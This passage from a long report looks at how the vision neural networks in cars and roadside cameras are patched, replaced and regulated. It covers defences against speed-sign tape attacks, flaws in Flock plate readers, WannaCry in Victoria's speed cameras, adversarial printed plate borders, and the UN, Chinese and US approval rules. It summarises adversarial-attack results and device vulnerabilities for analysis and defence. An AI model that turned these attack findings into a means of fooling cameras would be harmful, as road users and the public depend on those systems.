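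A limit on acceleration helps even if the car accepts a false speed-limit reading. At 3 mph per second, a car takes about 17 seconds to go from 35 to 85 mph, and at 1 mph per second it takes 50. Slower acceleration gives an attentive driver more time to notice and brake, but it does not protect a driver who is looking at a phone. The car also takes longer to reach the right speed when a genuine sign raises the limit.

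Requiring several consistent readings before accepting a speed limit helps against brief errors, including an image projected for a fraction of a second, but much less against a sticker that fools the network throughout the approach. In cars that use spatial memorization, where the first detection counts until the car has passed the sign, requiring more readings would make it harder to make the car register a false sign but easier to hide a real one.

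The carmaker still has to test and release these rules, but engineers can list the inputs a rule affects, such as every reading above 80. A carmaker can also add the rule to its own cruise-control software if the camera supplier no longer supports the camera.

### Filters for suspicious image regions

A filter searches each image for regions that look like an attack and either covers them or discards what the network detects there. Because the filter leaves the sign detector unchanged, a maker can in principle add one to a network it cannot retrain.

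Ma and colleagues tested two defences, NAPGuard and NutNet. NAPGuard let 83% of the attacks through. At that rate, it protects no better than cutting exposure by 17%, from 19.5 years per car to 16.2. NutNet stopped more attacks but also made the system miss almost all the real signs, so switching sign recognition off would have protected drivers better, with few additional signs lost.

A filter has to process every image before the car can act on it. At 30 images a second, a filter that takes 10 milliseconds uses almost a third of the time available for each image, on a chip that may already be fully occupied. The filter also has to distinguish attacks from the stickers, graffiti and dirt found on real signs. If attackers know how the filter works, they can design a pattern that fools both it and the detector, so a success rate measured against older patterns probably overstates how much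 protection the filter provides.

### Switching functions off or restricting them

Turning off sign recognition protects every car that receives the change from sign attacks and frees computing power, but drivers also lose every correct reading. No malicious attacks have been documented, and a sign display may remind a driver every day of a speed limit they missed, so a carmaker would need strong evidence of danger to justify turning the feature off.

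Disconnecting the sign reading from the cruise control would take less away from the driver, who would lose only the convenience of adopting a limit with a tap of the lever. The dashboard might still show 85 next to a taped sign, but the car would keep the speed the driver had chosen. In McAfee's tests, this would have prevented every case of acceleration.

A maker can also restrict where or how people use a function. According to The Verge's *Tesla's new update restricts Autopilot to the speed limit on undivided roads* (2016), a December 2016 update held cars on those roads to the posted limit while Autopilot was engaged. Drivers could previously exceed it by 5 mph. Such a restriction works only if the car has the correct limit. If the car takes the limit from its camera, tape that makes the camera misread a sign as 85 also raises the cap.

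The best available evidence on restrictions comes from the Autosteer recall, although it concerns inattentive drivers rather than attacks. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains that the agency examined 956 crashes before the recall and found a pattern of driver inattention and misuse across all Tesla models and hardware versions. The remedy monitored drivers more strictly and could suspend their use of Autopilot for a week after repeated warnings.

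Four months after the release began, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the remedy worked. *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. The count does not show that the remedy was useless, because the document gives neither the distance these cars drove nor the number of crashes expected without the update. But NHTSA also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in the timing of warnings before and after the update. This may be relevant to the 2014–2016 cars, which have no cabin camera.

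Part of the remedy was a setting that made it clearer when Autosteer had switched off. It was off by default in cars already sold, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists this among the reasons for the investigation. In the exposure formula, a car with the update but with the setting off would count as patched, although nothing had changed for that driver. A maker that restricts a function to block an attack has to make the restriction permanent and count the cars in which it is active.

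### Replacing the camera

Replacing the camera and its computer removes the old network and the chip it ran on. This requires paying for parts and labour, and the new hardware has to fit the car's mounting, wiring and software. Stumpf writes that replacement was not practical for the EyeQ3 Teslas because Tesla's next generation of hardware was so different. The EyeQ3 cars had one front camera, while the next generation had several around the car.

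Even where a replacement fits, it reaches fewer cars than a download because owners have to bring their cars in. If 60% of owners did so by the end of the first year, average exposure would fall from 19.5 years per car to about 8.4. An over-the-air patch that reached 90% of cars would reduce it to 2.8.

A newer camera may have its own weaknesses. In 2019, a team at the Chinese company Tencent made a newer Tesla change lanes by placing small stickers on the road. That car had no Mobileye camera, so McAfee's tape would not have affected it.

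## How are cameras on streets and roads kept up to date?

Whether a roadside camera gets new software depends largely on the contract that covers it. A car has one maker and usually one owner, but a roadside camera can involve a police force, a supplier, a mobile operator, a maintenance firm and an independent tester. Often only one of them is allowed to change the software.

### Leased and owned cameras

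The United States has more than 100,000 number-plate readers, most of them from the American company Flock Safety, according to Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast*. Flock's customers are cities, towns, neighbourhoods and businesses. The Texas town of Addison uses 65 Flock readers, according to the Addison Police Department's *Flock Safety FAQs*. Flock Safety (2025) states that it owns the cameras and maintains them for its customers. A flat annual fee covers installation, maintenance and the mobile connection.

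A government can also run its own network. In the Australian state of Victoria, the justice department managed the fixed speed and red-light cameras in 2017. It hired three camera suppliers, five testing firms and an independent reviewer, according to the Road Safety Camera Commissioner's *Report to the Minister for Police on the Malware Infection* (2018).

Signal-detection cameras tend to get less attention. A road authority typically buys them with a junction's other equipment, and a technician may have to open the roadside cabinet to update them. If a camera fails, the signals can usually fall back on fixed timings, so an outdated network is more likely to cause delays than danger.

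| | Leased as a service | Owned by the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who installs updates | The supplier, usually over the mobile network | Staff or a contractor, often after the authority approves the work |
| Who pays for new hardware | The supplier, unless the contract says otherwise | The authority |
| What the authority can check | Mainly what the supplier reports | The device itself, if the contract allows it and staff have the skills |
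| What happens when the contract ends | The supplier switches off or removes the cameras | The cameras stay, but may lose software support |

A supplier on a flat fee earns nothing extra for replacing an ageing camera, so it has a reason to keep old hardware in service. A city that owns its cameras has a similar reason, because it pays for replacements itself. Either kind of contract can state how soon the supplier must fix a flaw, who must tell the customer about it, and whether the price includes retraining the neural network. If the contract requires only a working camera, a ten-year-old network that still reads most plates may satisfy it. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act adds further duties, which a later section covers.

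A customer that leases its cameras can change supplier, which replaces the camera, its computer and its network in one step. Denver dropped Flock in February 2026 after a public backlash and now has a contract with Axon, another police supplier, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026) reports that by August, more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions had cancelled, suspended or rejected a contract or switched off cameras that year. The count comes from DeFlock, a group that opposes the cameras. The backlash was mostly about surveillance, not outdated software.

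Updates are easier if the neural network runs on a server instead of in the camera. The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026), citing an investigation by Wired and 404 Media, reports that a Flock reader finds vehicles and plates and crops the images, while Flock's servers read the plate number. Flock could therefore replace the plate-reading network for all its customers at once, without sending anything to a camera. Only a new detector would have to be sent over the mobile network, and it would need a signature, like a car's update, and have to fit the camera's chip.

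### Flaws in Flock's plate readers

In March 2025, a researcher who had obtained a Flock Safety license plate reader told the company about weaknesses in it. Flock's *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (May 2025) listed four: an active debugging interface, login details in the software, connection details in the software, and unencrypted program code. Flock rated the danger as low because an attacker would need physical access to a device high on a pole. It saw no need at the time to repair readers already installed, but it promised to address the flaws through over-the-air updates and safer factory settings for new devices.

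Public databases give each known software flaw a number and often a severity score from 0 to 10. GCVE's *CVE-2025-47824* (2025) records the unencrypted code in Flock's license plate readers with system software up to version 2.2, and lists a score of 2.0. The standards institute NIST scored it 2.4. Both scores count as low, in line with Flock's view.

Two records from October 2025 fit that view less well. NIST's *CVE-2025-59403* describes administrative functions that required no login. Anyone on the same local network as the camera could use them, so an attacker would not have to open the case. *CVE-2025-59407*, published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, concerns a secret key that Flock shipped inside its software. The flaw has a critical severity score of 9.8. Scores that high normally go to flaws that can be exploited over a network without a login. The actual damage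 would depend on what the key opens, which the record does not specify.

On 5 November 2025, the researcher published a paper collecting his findings. Flock replied the next day that exploiting the flaws would require physical access and close knowledge of the hardware, and that customers did not need to do anything. It said it would fix the flaws through hardware and software updates.

Flock's position shifted again in March 2026. In *Flock Safety Cybersecurity*, Castaldo (2026), the company's head of information security, writes that the findings were legitimate but of low severity. He says Flock's staff had already discovered all of them and had either fixed them or scheduled the work for 2025. He also argues that the researcher's camera was unrepresentative because it had never gone to a customer or received the updates that cameras download once they register with Flock's servers.

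A separate incident showed that Flock can update cameras in the field. Some of its Condor cameras, which record video and can turn and zoom, were open to anyone on the internet. Flock told police departments that it had corrected the fault and sent security updates to the affected cameras, according to WPTV's *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach*. Castaldo blames a mobile operator for moving a small number of cameras onto the public network. He denies that outsiders could delete or change recordings, but WPTV reports that they could delete video. In 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves*, a reporter confirmed the live access by watching himself on the stream as he walked in front of two cameras.

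### Did Flock patch or replace the readers?

Flock and its critics agree that the readers run a modified version of Android, Google's phone operating system, and that Flock is responsible for updating it. They disagree about whether the company has done so.

The researcher had written that the readers used Android Things, a discontinued version of Android for connected devices. Castaldo denies that any Flock product ever used it. He says Flock uses a version of Android adapted by the chip maker Qualcomm and will continue to backport security patches, which means writing them itself for software the original supplier no longer maintains.

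van Pelt, in *Trust Me, Bro*, a reply on a website critical of Flock, calls the name irrelevant because support for all the versions in question ended by 2021. He accepts that Flock may have backported fixes to Android's public code, but argues that it cannot do this for the parts that Qualcomm keeps secret. He also found no published list of fixes. He goes too far in claiming that Flock disclosed nothing before November 2025, since its advisory dates from May. His complaint that Flock failed to notify customers directly is stronger: Iowa's Department of Public Safety, which uses Flock, confirmed that it had received no notice.

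In September 2026, a leak site published a copy of the storage from a Flock camera that hackers had taken from the roadside. Lee (2026), in *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials*, found that Flock had built the camera's system software on 5 June 2025. The software was based on Android 8.1, which Google released in 2017 and supported until 2021, and its latest listed security patches were from June 2018. The current version is Android 17 (Hackaday, *This Week In Security*, 2026). Lee names two known flaws that the camera probably still had, although fixes came out in 2018 and 2021. He could not test for them because he did not have the camera.

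Castaldo's explanation for the first camera cannot apply to this one, because it had been in service. Its software dates from a month after Flock's first advisory, so Flock was still producing new software for such plate readers but basing it on old underlying software. The patch date alone does not prove that every flaw remained, because it is a label in a settings file and engineers can fix a flaw without changing the label. Lee also found login details written into the software, a weakness Flock had acknowledged in May 2025.

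In May 2025, Flock wrote that a thief could not get at footage because the camera kept it only briefly. But the hackers extracted about 1.6 million images and 27,000 video clips from 21 days, and found the decryption key on the same device, according to TechRadar's *Hackers find huge security flaw in Flock’s surveillance cameras*. The Blaze reports that the camera's logs contained some 27,000 error messages about full storage, which suggests that the hardware had difficulty handling its existing tasks. The damage may be limited to that camera, since a former Secret Service cybercrime expert saw no sign that the hackers had compromised Flock's wider cloud network (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive*).

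Flock responded that nobody had submitted the findings through its reporting process and that it lacked the detail to assess them. Six days after Lee's article, Flock Safety's *Flock Security Testing 2026* announced that the company had fixed the critical and high-severity problems found in a test by the security firm Bishop Fox, and that the fixes had been independently verified. Van Pelt had earlier pointed out that a member of Bishop Fox's board co-founded a security group with Castaldo.

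Flock has updated at least some software, but nobody outside the company can tell how many of its license plate readers are free of the 2025 flaws. The company does not appear to have announced plans to replace the older readers. A customer that wants to be sure could ask for the patch level of each camera on its streets and the right to have one tested.

### WannaCry in Victoria's speed cameras

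On 6 June 2017, a variant of WannaCry reached the computers that control Victoria's speed and red-light cameras. WannaCry is malicious software that spreads by itself between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft patched in March 2017. Most variants encrypt files and demand a ransom. The Road Safety Camera Commissioner later found that nobody was keeping the camera computers up to date with security patches.

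The network had grown without an overall plan and linked the camera sites unnecessarily. Each infected computer tried network addresses in sequence, then at random. In one part of the network, the virus reached 55 systems in just over 90 minutes. The Commissioner's analysts obtained logs from 102 of the infected systems, all of which were infected within 48 hours.

This variant infected Windows 7 computers without encrypting their files. It could not infect the older Windows XP and Windows 2000 computers but made them crash and restart. That difference helps explain why the published counts vary:

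- The department's first list, from 22 June, had 55 cameras.
- Technology Decisions' *Vic traffic cameras weren't compromised by WannaCry* cites 43 infected Windows 7 control units from one supplier, Redflex, from the Commissioner's interim report.
- webBikeWorld's *Fines issued despite camera virus* gives 110 of the state's 280 fixed cameras.
- Newcastle Herald's *Vic cyber attack recommendations ignored* gives about 160.

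The 102 systems with logs are the best documented, but the true number may be higher because other logs were overwritten before anyone saved them.

Nobody found the source of the virus, but the Commissioner narrowed it down to seven sites where someone was testing or maintaining equipment that morning. The analysts saw no indication that this variant could spread by USB stick, which a department representative had blamed. One testing firm reported an infected laptop, which the firm believed had caught the virus from the cameras a day after the outbreak began.

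A camera supplier noticed unusual failures on 7 June and confirmed the virus on 15 June. It needed a work authority from the department before it could repair the computers, and requested one the next day. By 21 June it had cleaned and patched all its Windows 7 systems. The police minister first heard of the infection on 22 June, when a radio presenter telephoned her.

Patching took about five days once it began. The department could have ordered it in March, but it had no software for managing patches and did not monitor the network at all times. Contractors also feared fines for admitting a fault, which the Commissioner thought discouraged early reporting. He considered adding patches to each camera's annual certification but called this far from ideal, since a computer patched three months ago can still lack the latest fix. His main recommendation was to separate the cameras from the contractors'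 computers and route all traffic through central firewalls. This would slow a future virus but leave the old flaws in place.

### What happened to the fines

In Victoria, two independent devices outside the infected computers measure speed, and they must agree before a speeding case can start. Two people then check the case separately. The Commissioner found no evidence that the virus had altered any penalty, and no one has produced a fine that it made incorrect. He based his finding on the system's design as well as on records, and he complained that the department had withheld information and removed the attachments from every email it gave him.

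After the interim report, police ordered the reissue of about 600 withdrawn fines and about 55,000 that they had suspended, according to webBikeWorld. Technology Decisions puts the number withdrawn at up to 8,000. 3AW, the radio station that broke the story, also gives a total of more than 50,000 in *Fines from infected cameras set to stand*.

The lasting effect was lost enforcement, as one supplier's sites recorded no offences for eight days because the department had deactivated them. The government accepted all the recommendations in May 2018 (Premier of Victoria, *Strengthening Victoria’s Road Safety Camera Network*, 2018). Two years after the attack, the outgoing Commissioner wrote that urgent improvements had still not happened, according to the Newcastle Herald.

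### A patched computer with the same network

Patching a roadside computer, like patching a car's radio software, does not make the vision network it runs harder to fool. The Windows patch in Victoria repaired a fault in file sharing but did not change the plate-reading software. Even a plate-reading network that resisted every known attack would have stopped working whenever the virus crashed its Windows XP computer.

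Poor device security can help someone fool a camera's neural network, because a thief who copies the camera's storage may find the detector's weights there. The copy won't include the plate-reading network's weights if that network runs only on the supplier's servers.

### A printed border around the plate

In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) tested what an attacker could do with a license plate reader's weights. They chose fast-alpr, an open-source reader that uses one network to find the plate and another to read the characters. Their attack is a printed border that sits behind the plate and covers none of it. They argue that the border is legal in Texas, though no court has ruled on one.

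They designed two borders for one car and one plate. The first was meant to stop the software from reading the plate correctly, and the second to make it report a specific different plate. They used commercial AI assistants to write all the code and spent less than $100. They then photographed the car with and without the borders, from up to about 15 metres away and in several kinds of light.

| Result | All conditions | Best conditions |
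|---|---|---|
| Fall in correct readings, first border | 49.2% | 60.0%, full sun |
| Readings as the chosen other plate, second border | 13.8% | 17.8%, dusk |

These falls are relative, so a reader that is right in 90% of images would be right in about 46% after a fall of 49.2%. At night with a camera flash, the first border had the opposite effect and raised the number of correct readings by 35%. Number plates reflect light straight back, so the flash made the plate stand out while the border helped the software find it. Many roadside readers light plates with infrared lamps, but Kalidasu and Ganapathy leave infrared cameras to future work. The daylight results may therefore not apply to such readers at night.

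A camera also takes more than one image of each passing car. The leaked Flock storage held about 32 images per vehicle. If a reader is right in 46% of images and takes only three independent ones, it fails on all three in about 16% of passes. Images from a single pass are not independent, so the true share is higher. The second border faces a similar obstacle. It produces the other plate in only a minority of images, so software that compares several readings could discard that reading.

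An earlier attack in *GRAPHITE* (2020), which used a printed plate holder, succeeded in 82.5% of images of a Washington plate and 67.5% of images of a Michigan plate. But the plate reader also misread the unaltered Michigan plate in 17.5% of images, so some of the successes on that plate may have been ordinary errors.

Neither test shows that a commercial reader is vulnerable. Kalidasu and Ganapathy deliberately did not try their borders on one, and do not claim that they would work on another car or reader. They suggest that a supplier could compress and resharpen images before reading them, limit unusually strong signals inside the network, or train the network on altered plates. A supplier that reads plates on its servers could add all three defenses without visiting a camera. Such a border also looks unnatural to people, and police can see it.

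### Accuracy from site to site

The same experiment offers some evidence on how a plate reader's accuracy depends on its camera's position. In the tests without a border, Kalidasu and Ganapathy measured how strongly fast-alpr's reading errors were related to the camera's distance and viewing angle, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (the strongest). The result was 0.54 for distance but only 0.14 for viewing angle, barely above the 0.13 they set as the limit for chance. Two identical readers could therefore perform differently because one is further from the traffic. However, the experiment used one car in a car park, and real sites also differ in speed, lighting and plate designs.

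There is even less evidence on how accuracy changes over years of service. Lamps grow dimmer and new plate designs appear, as the first section described, but measuring the effect would require checking the same cameras repeatedly. An authority could have people read 1,000 plates per site each year and compare their readings with the camera's. If the camera gets 95% right, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. A result of 92% the following year would point to a real decline, while 94% could be chance.

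Even a small decline matters on a busy road. The leaked camera photographed between 3,300 and 4,500 vehicles a day, according to The Blaze. Each additional percentage point of misread plates would add 33 to 45 wrong readings a day, any of which might match a car the police are looking for.

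## Who must approve a changed model in a car, and who can order a fix?

The contract largely settles who may change the software in a roadside camera, but for a car the law decides, and it varies by country. In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority must certify a vehicle design before sale (type approval) and must also agree to some later software changes. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and the road safety agency NHTSA acts when it suspects a defect.

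Many of the approval rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body known as WP.29. Countries that have joined its 1958 agreement can make its numbered regulations compulsory. Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and Regulation 156 on software updates matter most for a retrained network. WP.29 adopted both in June 2020, according to *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System* (Zastrow, 2021), a presentation by a Stellantis engineer who chaired the technical committee of OICA, the global carmakers' association.

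### Regulation 155 and the duties after sale

Traditional approval rules set pass-or-fail tests for parts, such as a test of a headlamp's brightness. Under Regulations 155 and 156, an authority mainly audits how the maker works. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guidance page from the British approval authority VCA, makers submit their management systems for assessment and VCA interviews the people involved.

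A cybersecurity management system is a set of procedures for finding, ranking and reducing the risks of attacks on a maker's vehicles. Under *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), the authority certifies this system for at most three years at a time. With a valid certificate, the maker can apply for approval of a vehicle type. The maker must assess the risks to that type, add protections and test them. The authority then checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the maker rated as high.

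The maker also has duties after sale:

- It must keep watching for attacks and new weaknesses, including in cars already registered, and check that its protections still work.
- It must deal with those that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe".
- It must be able to analyse attempted attacks using data from the vehicles.
- It must report to the authority at least once a year.

The authority checks the report and can require the maker to fix protections that no longer work. If the maker's response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the maker's certificate, and the type approvals that depend on it may be withdrawn too. The threat of withdrawal is serious for a company that wants to keep selling cars, but it is weaker once the company has stopped.

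These duties have no fixed end date, because the regulation defines a post-production phase that lasts until no vehicle of the type is in operation. That could be decades after the last one left the factory. The approval documents, which include the results of the risk assessment, need to remain available for only 10 years after production ends. If the last cars of a type stay in use for 20 years, the records of which attacks the maker considered could disappear halfway through. The regulation also doesn't define a "reasonable" response time in days or months.

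Most cars on European roads are also too old for Regulation 155. According to VCA's page, it has applied to new vehicle types in the European Union since July 2022 and to types already approved since July 2024. The average EU car was 12.7 years old in 2024. The 2014 to 2016 Teslas that McAfee fooled with a strip of tape were never subject to the regulation.

A camera supplier has no direct duty to the authority under this regulation, because only vehicle makers can obtain the approval. The carmaker must identify and manage the risks from its suppliers, and VCA points to contracts as a way to do this. If a supplier stops work on a network, the authority can put pressure only on the carmaker, which may be unable to retrain the network alone.

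### Regulation 156 and the RXSWIN

Regulation 156 applies to vehicles that permit software updates. It governs how a maker carries out updates but doesn't require the maker to offer any. Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, a software directory's copy of the original legal text, sets out a second audited system, for managing software updates. The system's certificate also lasts up to three years, but existing type approvals stay valid if it expires. Under this regulation, a maker can therefore stop updating an old model without losing that model's approval.

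VCA gives July 2024 as the general date from which the rule applies to new EU vehicle types. For makers that change approved characteristics of cars after registration, the rule has applied to new types since July 2022 and to all new complete vehicles since July 2026.

The regulation introduced the RXSWIN, a number that identifies the software approved for a vehicle system under a given UN regulation. The X stands for the regulation's number, so steering software, which comes under Regulation 79, has an R79SWIN. An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the diagnostic socket that workshops use and check whether an authority has approved that software.

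The maker has to change the RXSWIN only if an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. Two cars with the same RXSWIN can therefore have different weights in their sign-recognition networks, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which network a car is running. The maker must keep a register of the software versions behind each number, with hashes or similar fingerprints, and show it to the authority on request.

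Makers that choose not to store the RXSWIN in the car must declare the software versions to the authority and update the declaration each time a version changes.

### One retrained network, two possible routes

Suppose a maker has retrained its sign-recognition network to read a new type of illuminated motorway sign, and wants to send it to cars already on European roads. Regulation 156 requires the maker to have procedures for working through several questions before release:

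| Question | In this example |
|---|---|
| Which cars should get the update, and does it fit them? | Cars with the right camera and chip, going by their last known configuration |
| Which other systems depend on the changed one? | The dashboard, and perhaps speed assistance and cruise control |
| Does it affect an approved system or a value used to approve it? | Depends on what uses the sign reading |
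| Do the old test results still cover the car? | Disputable, because all the weights may be new |
| Does it add or alter a function? | It reads one more type of sign |

The maker answers these questions itself and records the answers, the update's purpose and confirmation that the software passed its tests. The authority has audited the procedure and can inspect the records, but it doesn't normally review each answer before release.

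If the car displays road signs only for the driver's convenience, and no approved system uses the sign readings, the maker may conclude that the update does not affect any approval. It can then release the updated network without asking anyone and keep the same RXSWIN.

In newer cars the answer is more likely to be yes. The European Union has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024, and many of these systems use the camera's sign readings. If the retrained network affects the approved system, the maker must notify the authority that granted the approval. The authority may accept that the car still meets the existing approval, or ask a technical service (an organisation that carries out approval tests) for a further test report. It then confirms, extends or refuses the approval.

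Zastrow uses steering to show how the numbering works, because speed assistance comes under EU rules rather than its own UN regulation. New steering software affects compliance with Regulation 79, so the maker applies for an extension. The certificate goes from "extension 00" to "extension 01", and the R79SWIN changes from 0023 to 0024. The maker tells the authorities that cars already registered may use version 0024, and only then installs it. At the car's next roadworthiness test, an inspector can check whether the number is authorised.

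On either route, the maker must make sure that the installation itself is safe. The car must have enough power to finish and be able to return to the old version or enter a safe state if something goes wrong. The owner must be able to find out beforehand what the update is for, what it changes and how long it takes. If the new network requires someone to recalibrate the camera, the update can proceed only with a skilled person present or in control of the process, so the owner might have to take the car to a workshop.

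The weak point is the maker's judgement about whether the old test results still cover the car. On a strict reading, they never cover a retrained model because its weights are new, though a looser reading would accept them if the function is the same and its average accuracy has not fallen. Regulation 156 sets no limit on negative flips and contains nothing about resistance to altered signs.

A new test by the authority may not help much either. Suppose the test uses 50 signs, and the new network misreads 2% of the signs that the old one read correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance that the test reveals none of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A type-approval test can confirm that the function still works in the chosen conditions, but it is too small to find rare errors reliably.

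### The 2026 amendments and the disputes that remain

WP.29 approved the first major revision of Regulation 156, the 01 series of amendments, in November 2025. Forty-two parties to the agreement voted for it and none against, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The page also summarises a later working paper, which says the revision requires an RXSWIN for every approval that a maker assesses when it updates registered cars, unless the maker plans no updates for the system. The paper proposes that makers should no longer have to declare each change of software version separately, because the declarations for individual regulations would cover it.

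For that to work, the other regulations also need rules on software numbers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a package that would add them to 13 regulations, including those on steering, automatic emergency braking and driver assistance. The package would also help owners of older cars.

One proposal would let a maker apply for separate approvals of the software for registered cars and for new ones. For example, a maker might put a faster chip in its cars from 2028 and train a larger network for it, while older cars with the slower chip need a smaller network. The maker could get approval for both networks and avoid repeating tests where possible.

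The other concerns cars that are no longer in production. The maker could still get an extension of the approval for a software update, because production would not count as definitively ended while the maker was seeking such extensions. Many of the cars that most need a retrained network are in this group. But the proposal does not oblige the maker to seek an extension.

GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated and connected vehicles, discussed the package in September 2026 but did not adopt it, and asked to see the revised text at its next session. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*, the revision would extend the software numbers to earlier versions of several regulations, so that cars approved under those versions could use them. It would also remove Regulation 155 from the package and drop a proposed requirement that automated lane keeping and driver assistance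 meet the newest version of Regulation 156.

At a meeting of another working party in February, the industry group OICA questioned the value of adding RXSWIN provisions to every regulation and warned of circular references to Regulation 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). The objection has some merit, since each new RXSWIN is another record to maintain, but without these numbers an inspector can't easily tell whether a car has the approved software.

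Countries also disagree about which authority should audit a maker. Germany reported that assessment and enforcement were harder in a case where one authority had certified the management system and another had approved the vehicle. It proposed that the same authority do both. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom replied that a management system covers a whole company and that the change would have huge consequences for makers that use several authorities. In May the two countries joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in submitting a common proposal on approval authorities, but the working group was still reviewing the subject in September.

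Owners face the risk that each authority will leave a problem to the other. If an authority in one country learns of an attack on a camera and an authority in another country holds the maker's security certificate, the two have to exchange information before either can judge the maker's response.

The working group is also considering whether parts such as a camera unit could have their own cybersecurity approval. This could give authorities direct influence over suppliers, which they do not currently have under Regulation 155. GRVA has adopted a clarification of the regulation's scope, and WP.29 is due to vote on it in March 2027. None of these proposals appears to include a method for makers to judge whether a retrained network is still the one the authority approved.

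### Monitoring drivers, fleets and driverless cars

Regulation 171 covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed continuously while the driver remains responsible. Much of it concerns monitoring the driver. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, the car must detect whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether the driver is looking at the road. Above 10 km/h, it must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds, step up the warning within three more seconds, and start a response to an unavailable driver at most ten seconds later. These steps can take up to 18 seconds, during which a car at 80 km/h travels 400 metres.

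This protects against a misread sign only if an attentive driver would notice the error. The regulation also lets the system corner harder than usual under certain conditions, one of which is that the car is not exceeding the speed limit the system has determined. If a sticker makes the system read a 50 km/h sign as 80, the car can meet that condition at 70 km/h.

A draft second revision of Regulation 171 would expand the monitoring of cars by requiring makers to report safety-critical occurrences to the approval authority and to submit periodic reports with specified data, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). It would also add requirements for speed limit assistance and apply the update rules of Regulation 156. GRVA adopted the draft in January 2026 and sent it to WP.29 for a vote in June.

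China's delegate asked whether anyone had checked how safe the earlier versions were before adding new functions, and Norway's asked something similar. The chair of the drafting group answered that each revision adds new uses and isn't meant to correct safety problems in the last one. GRVA's chair said the group would welcome safety data from all delegations. Manufacturers' reports could eventually provide some of this data, but the question was fair to ask before expanding what the systems may do.

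WP.29 adopted a new regulation for self-driving cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation relies more on the maker's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's delegate explained in a session summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Authorities audit the safety management system, which must cover the automated driving system's whole life. Makers must continuously monitor how the vehicles perform and report the results, according to UN News (2026).

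A parallel Global Technical Regulation is meant for countries outside the type-approval agreement as well. It also includes monitoring and reporting after deployment, to promote safety over the vehicles' lives (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). It doesn't bind American makers by itself. The American delegate told GRVA in January that the United States intended to publish the draft for public comment.

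Monitoring in service can detect crashes, hard braking and drivers taking over, but it is less likely to detect a misread sign that had no visible consequence. A report on safety-critical occurrences could therefore be complete without mentioning a sticker that had caused hundreds of cars to misread a sign.

### China's filing system

China also approves vehicles before sale, but its government sees more of the updates than an authority applying Regulation 156 would. Since 2022, its industry ministry has required makers to file each over-the-air update before releasing it. What happens next depends on the content:

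- If the update does not affect safety, emissions, energy use or theft protection, the maker can go ahead after filing.
- If it affects any of these, the maker has to submit evidence that the car still meets the rules. A change to an approved technical value also needs a change to the product's approval.
- If it adds or changes automated driving that does not need constant supervision, the ministry has to approve it.

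A retrained sign-recognition network for driver assistance would probably belong in the second group if it affects how the car brakes or sets its speed. If the update only improves the dashboard display, the maker could argue for the first group. The maker's classification still matters, as it does under Regulation 156, but in China even a first-group update is recorded with the ministry before release.

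In February 2025 the ministry and the market regulator issued a joint notice that bars makers from using over-the-air updates to conceal defects or avoid responsibility for them. A maker that fixes a safety defect over the air must treat the update as a recall and file a plan with the market regulator. A compulsory national standard on vehicle software updates, GB 44496, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation 156, it covers the maker's procedures and the safe installation of updates in the car.

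China has used this approach on a large scale. In January 2024 Tesla recalled about 1.6 million cars there over the risk that drivers would misuse Autosteer, and fixed them mainly with an over-the-air update. Tesla had issued an American recall for a similar problem a few weeks earlier.

### The American system

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no authority approves a design or a retrained network beforehand. If the new network is an ordinary improvement, the maker can send it to every car overnight. This lets makers protect cars against a newly published attack sooner, but it can also spread a network with new errors faster.

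A maker that discovers a defect in its cars that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents must notify NHTSA within five working days and fix the defect without charge. The fix can be an over-the-air update, but it is still legally a recall. If a maker refuses, NHTSA can investigate, hold a hearing and order a recall, which the maker can contest in court. In practice, nearly all makers recall their cars before NHTSA orders them to.

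| | UN rules, as applied in the EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Authority approves the design | Ministry approves the design | Maker certifies its own cars |
| Before an update | Maker judges whether an approval is affected and notifies the authority if so | Maker files every update; some need approval | No approval needed |
| Who can require a fix | Approval and market authorities, and the European Commission | Market regulator | NHTSA |

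In the United States, a maker must provide a free recall remedy only for cars first bought no more than 15 years before the recall notice, but the average American car probably lasts 18 to 22 years. A software remedy costs so little per car that a maker has no strong reason to exclude older cars, but a replacement camera costs more.

### Tesla's Autosteer recall

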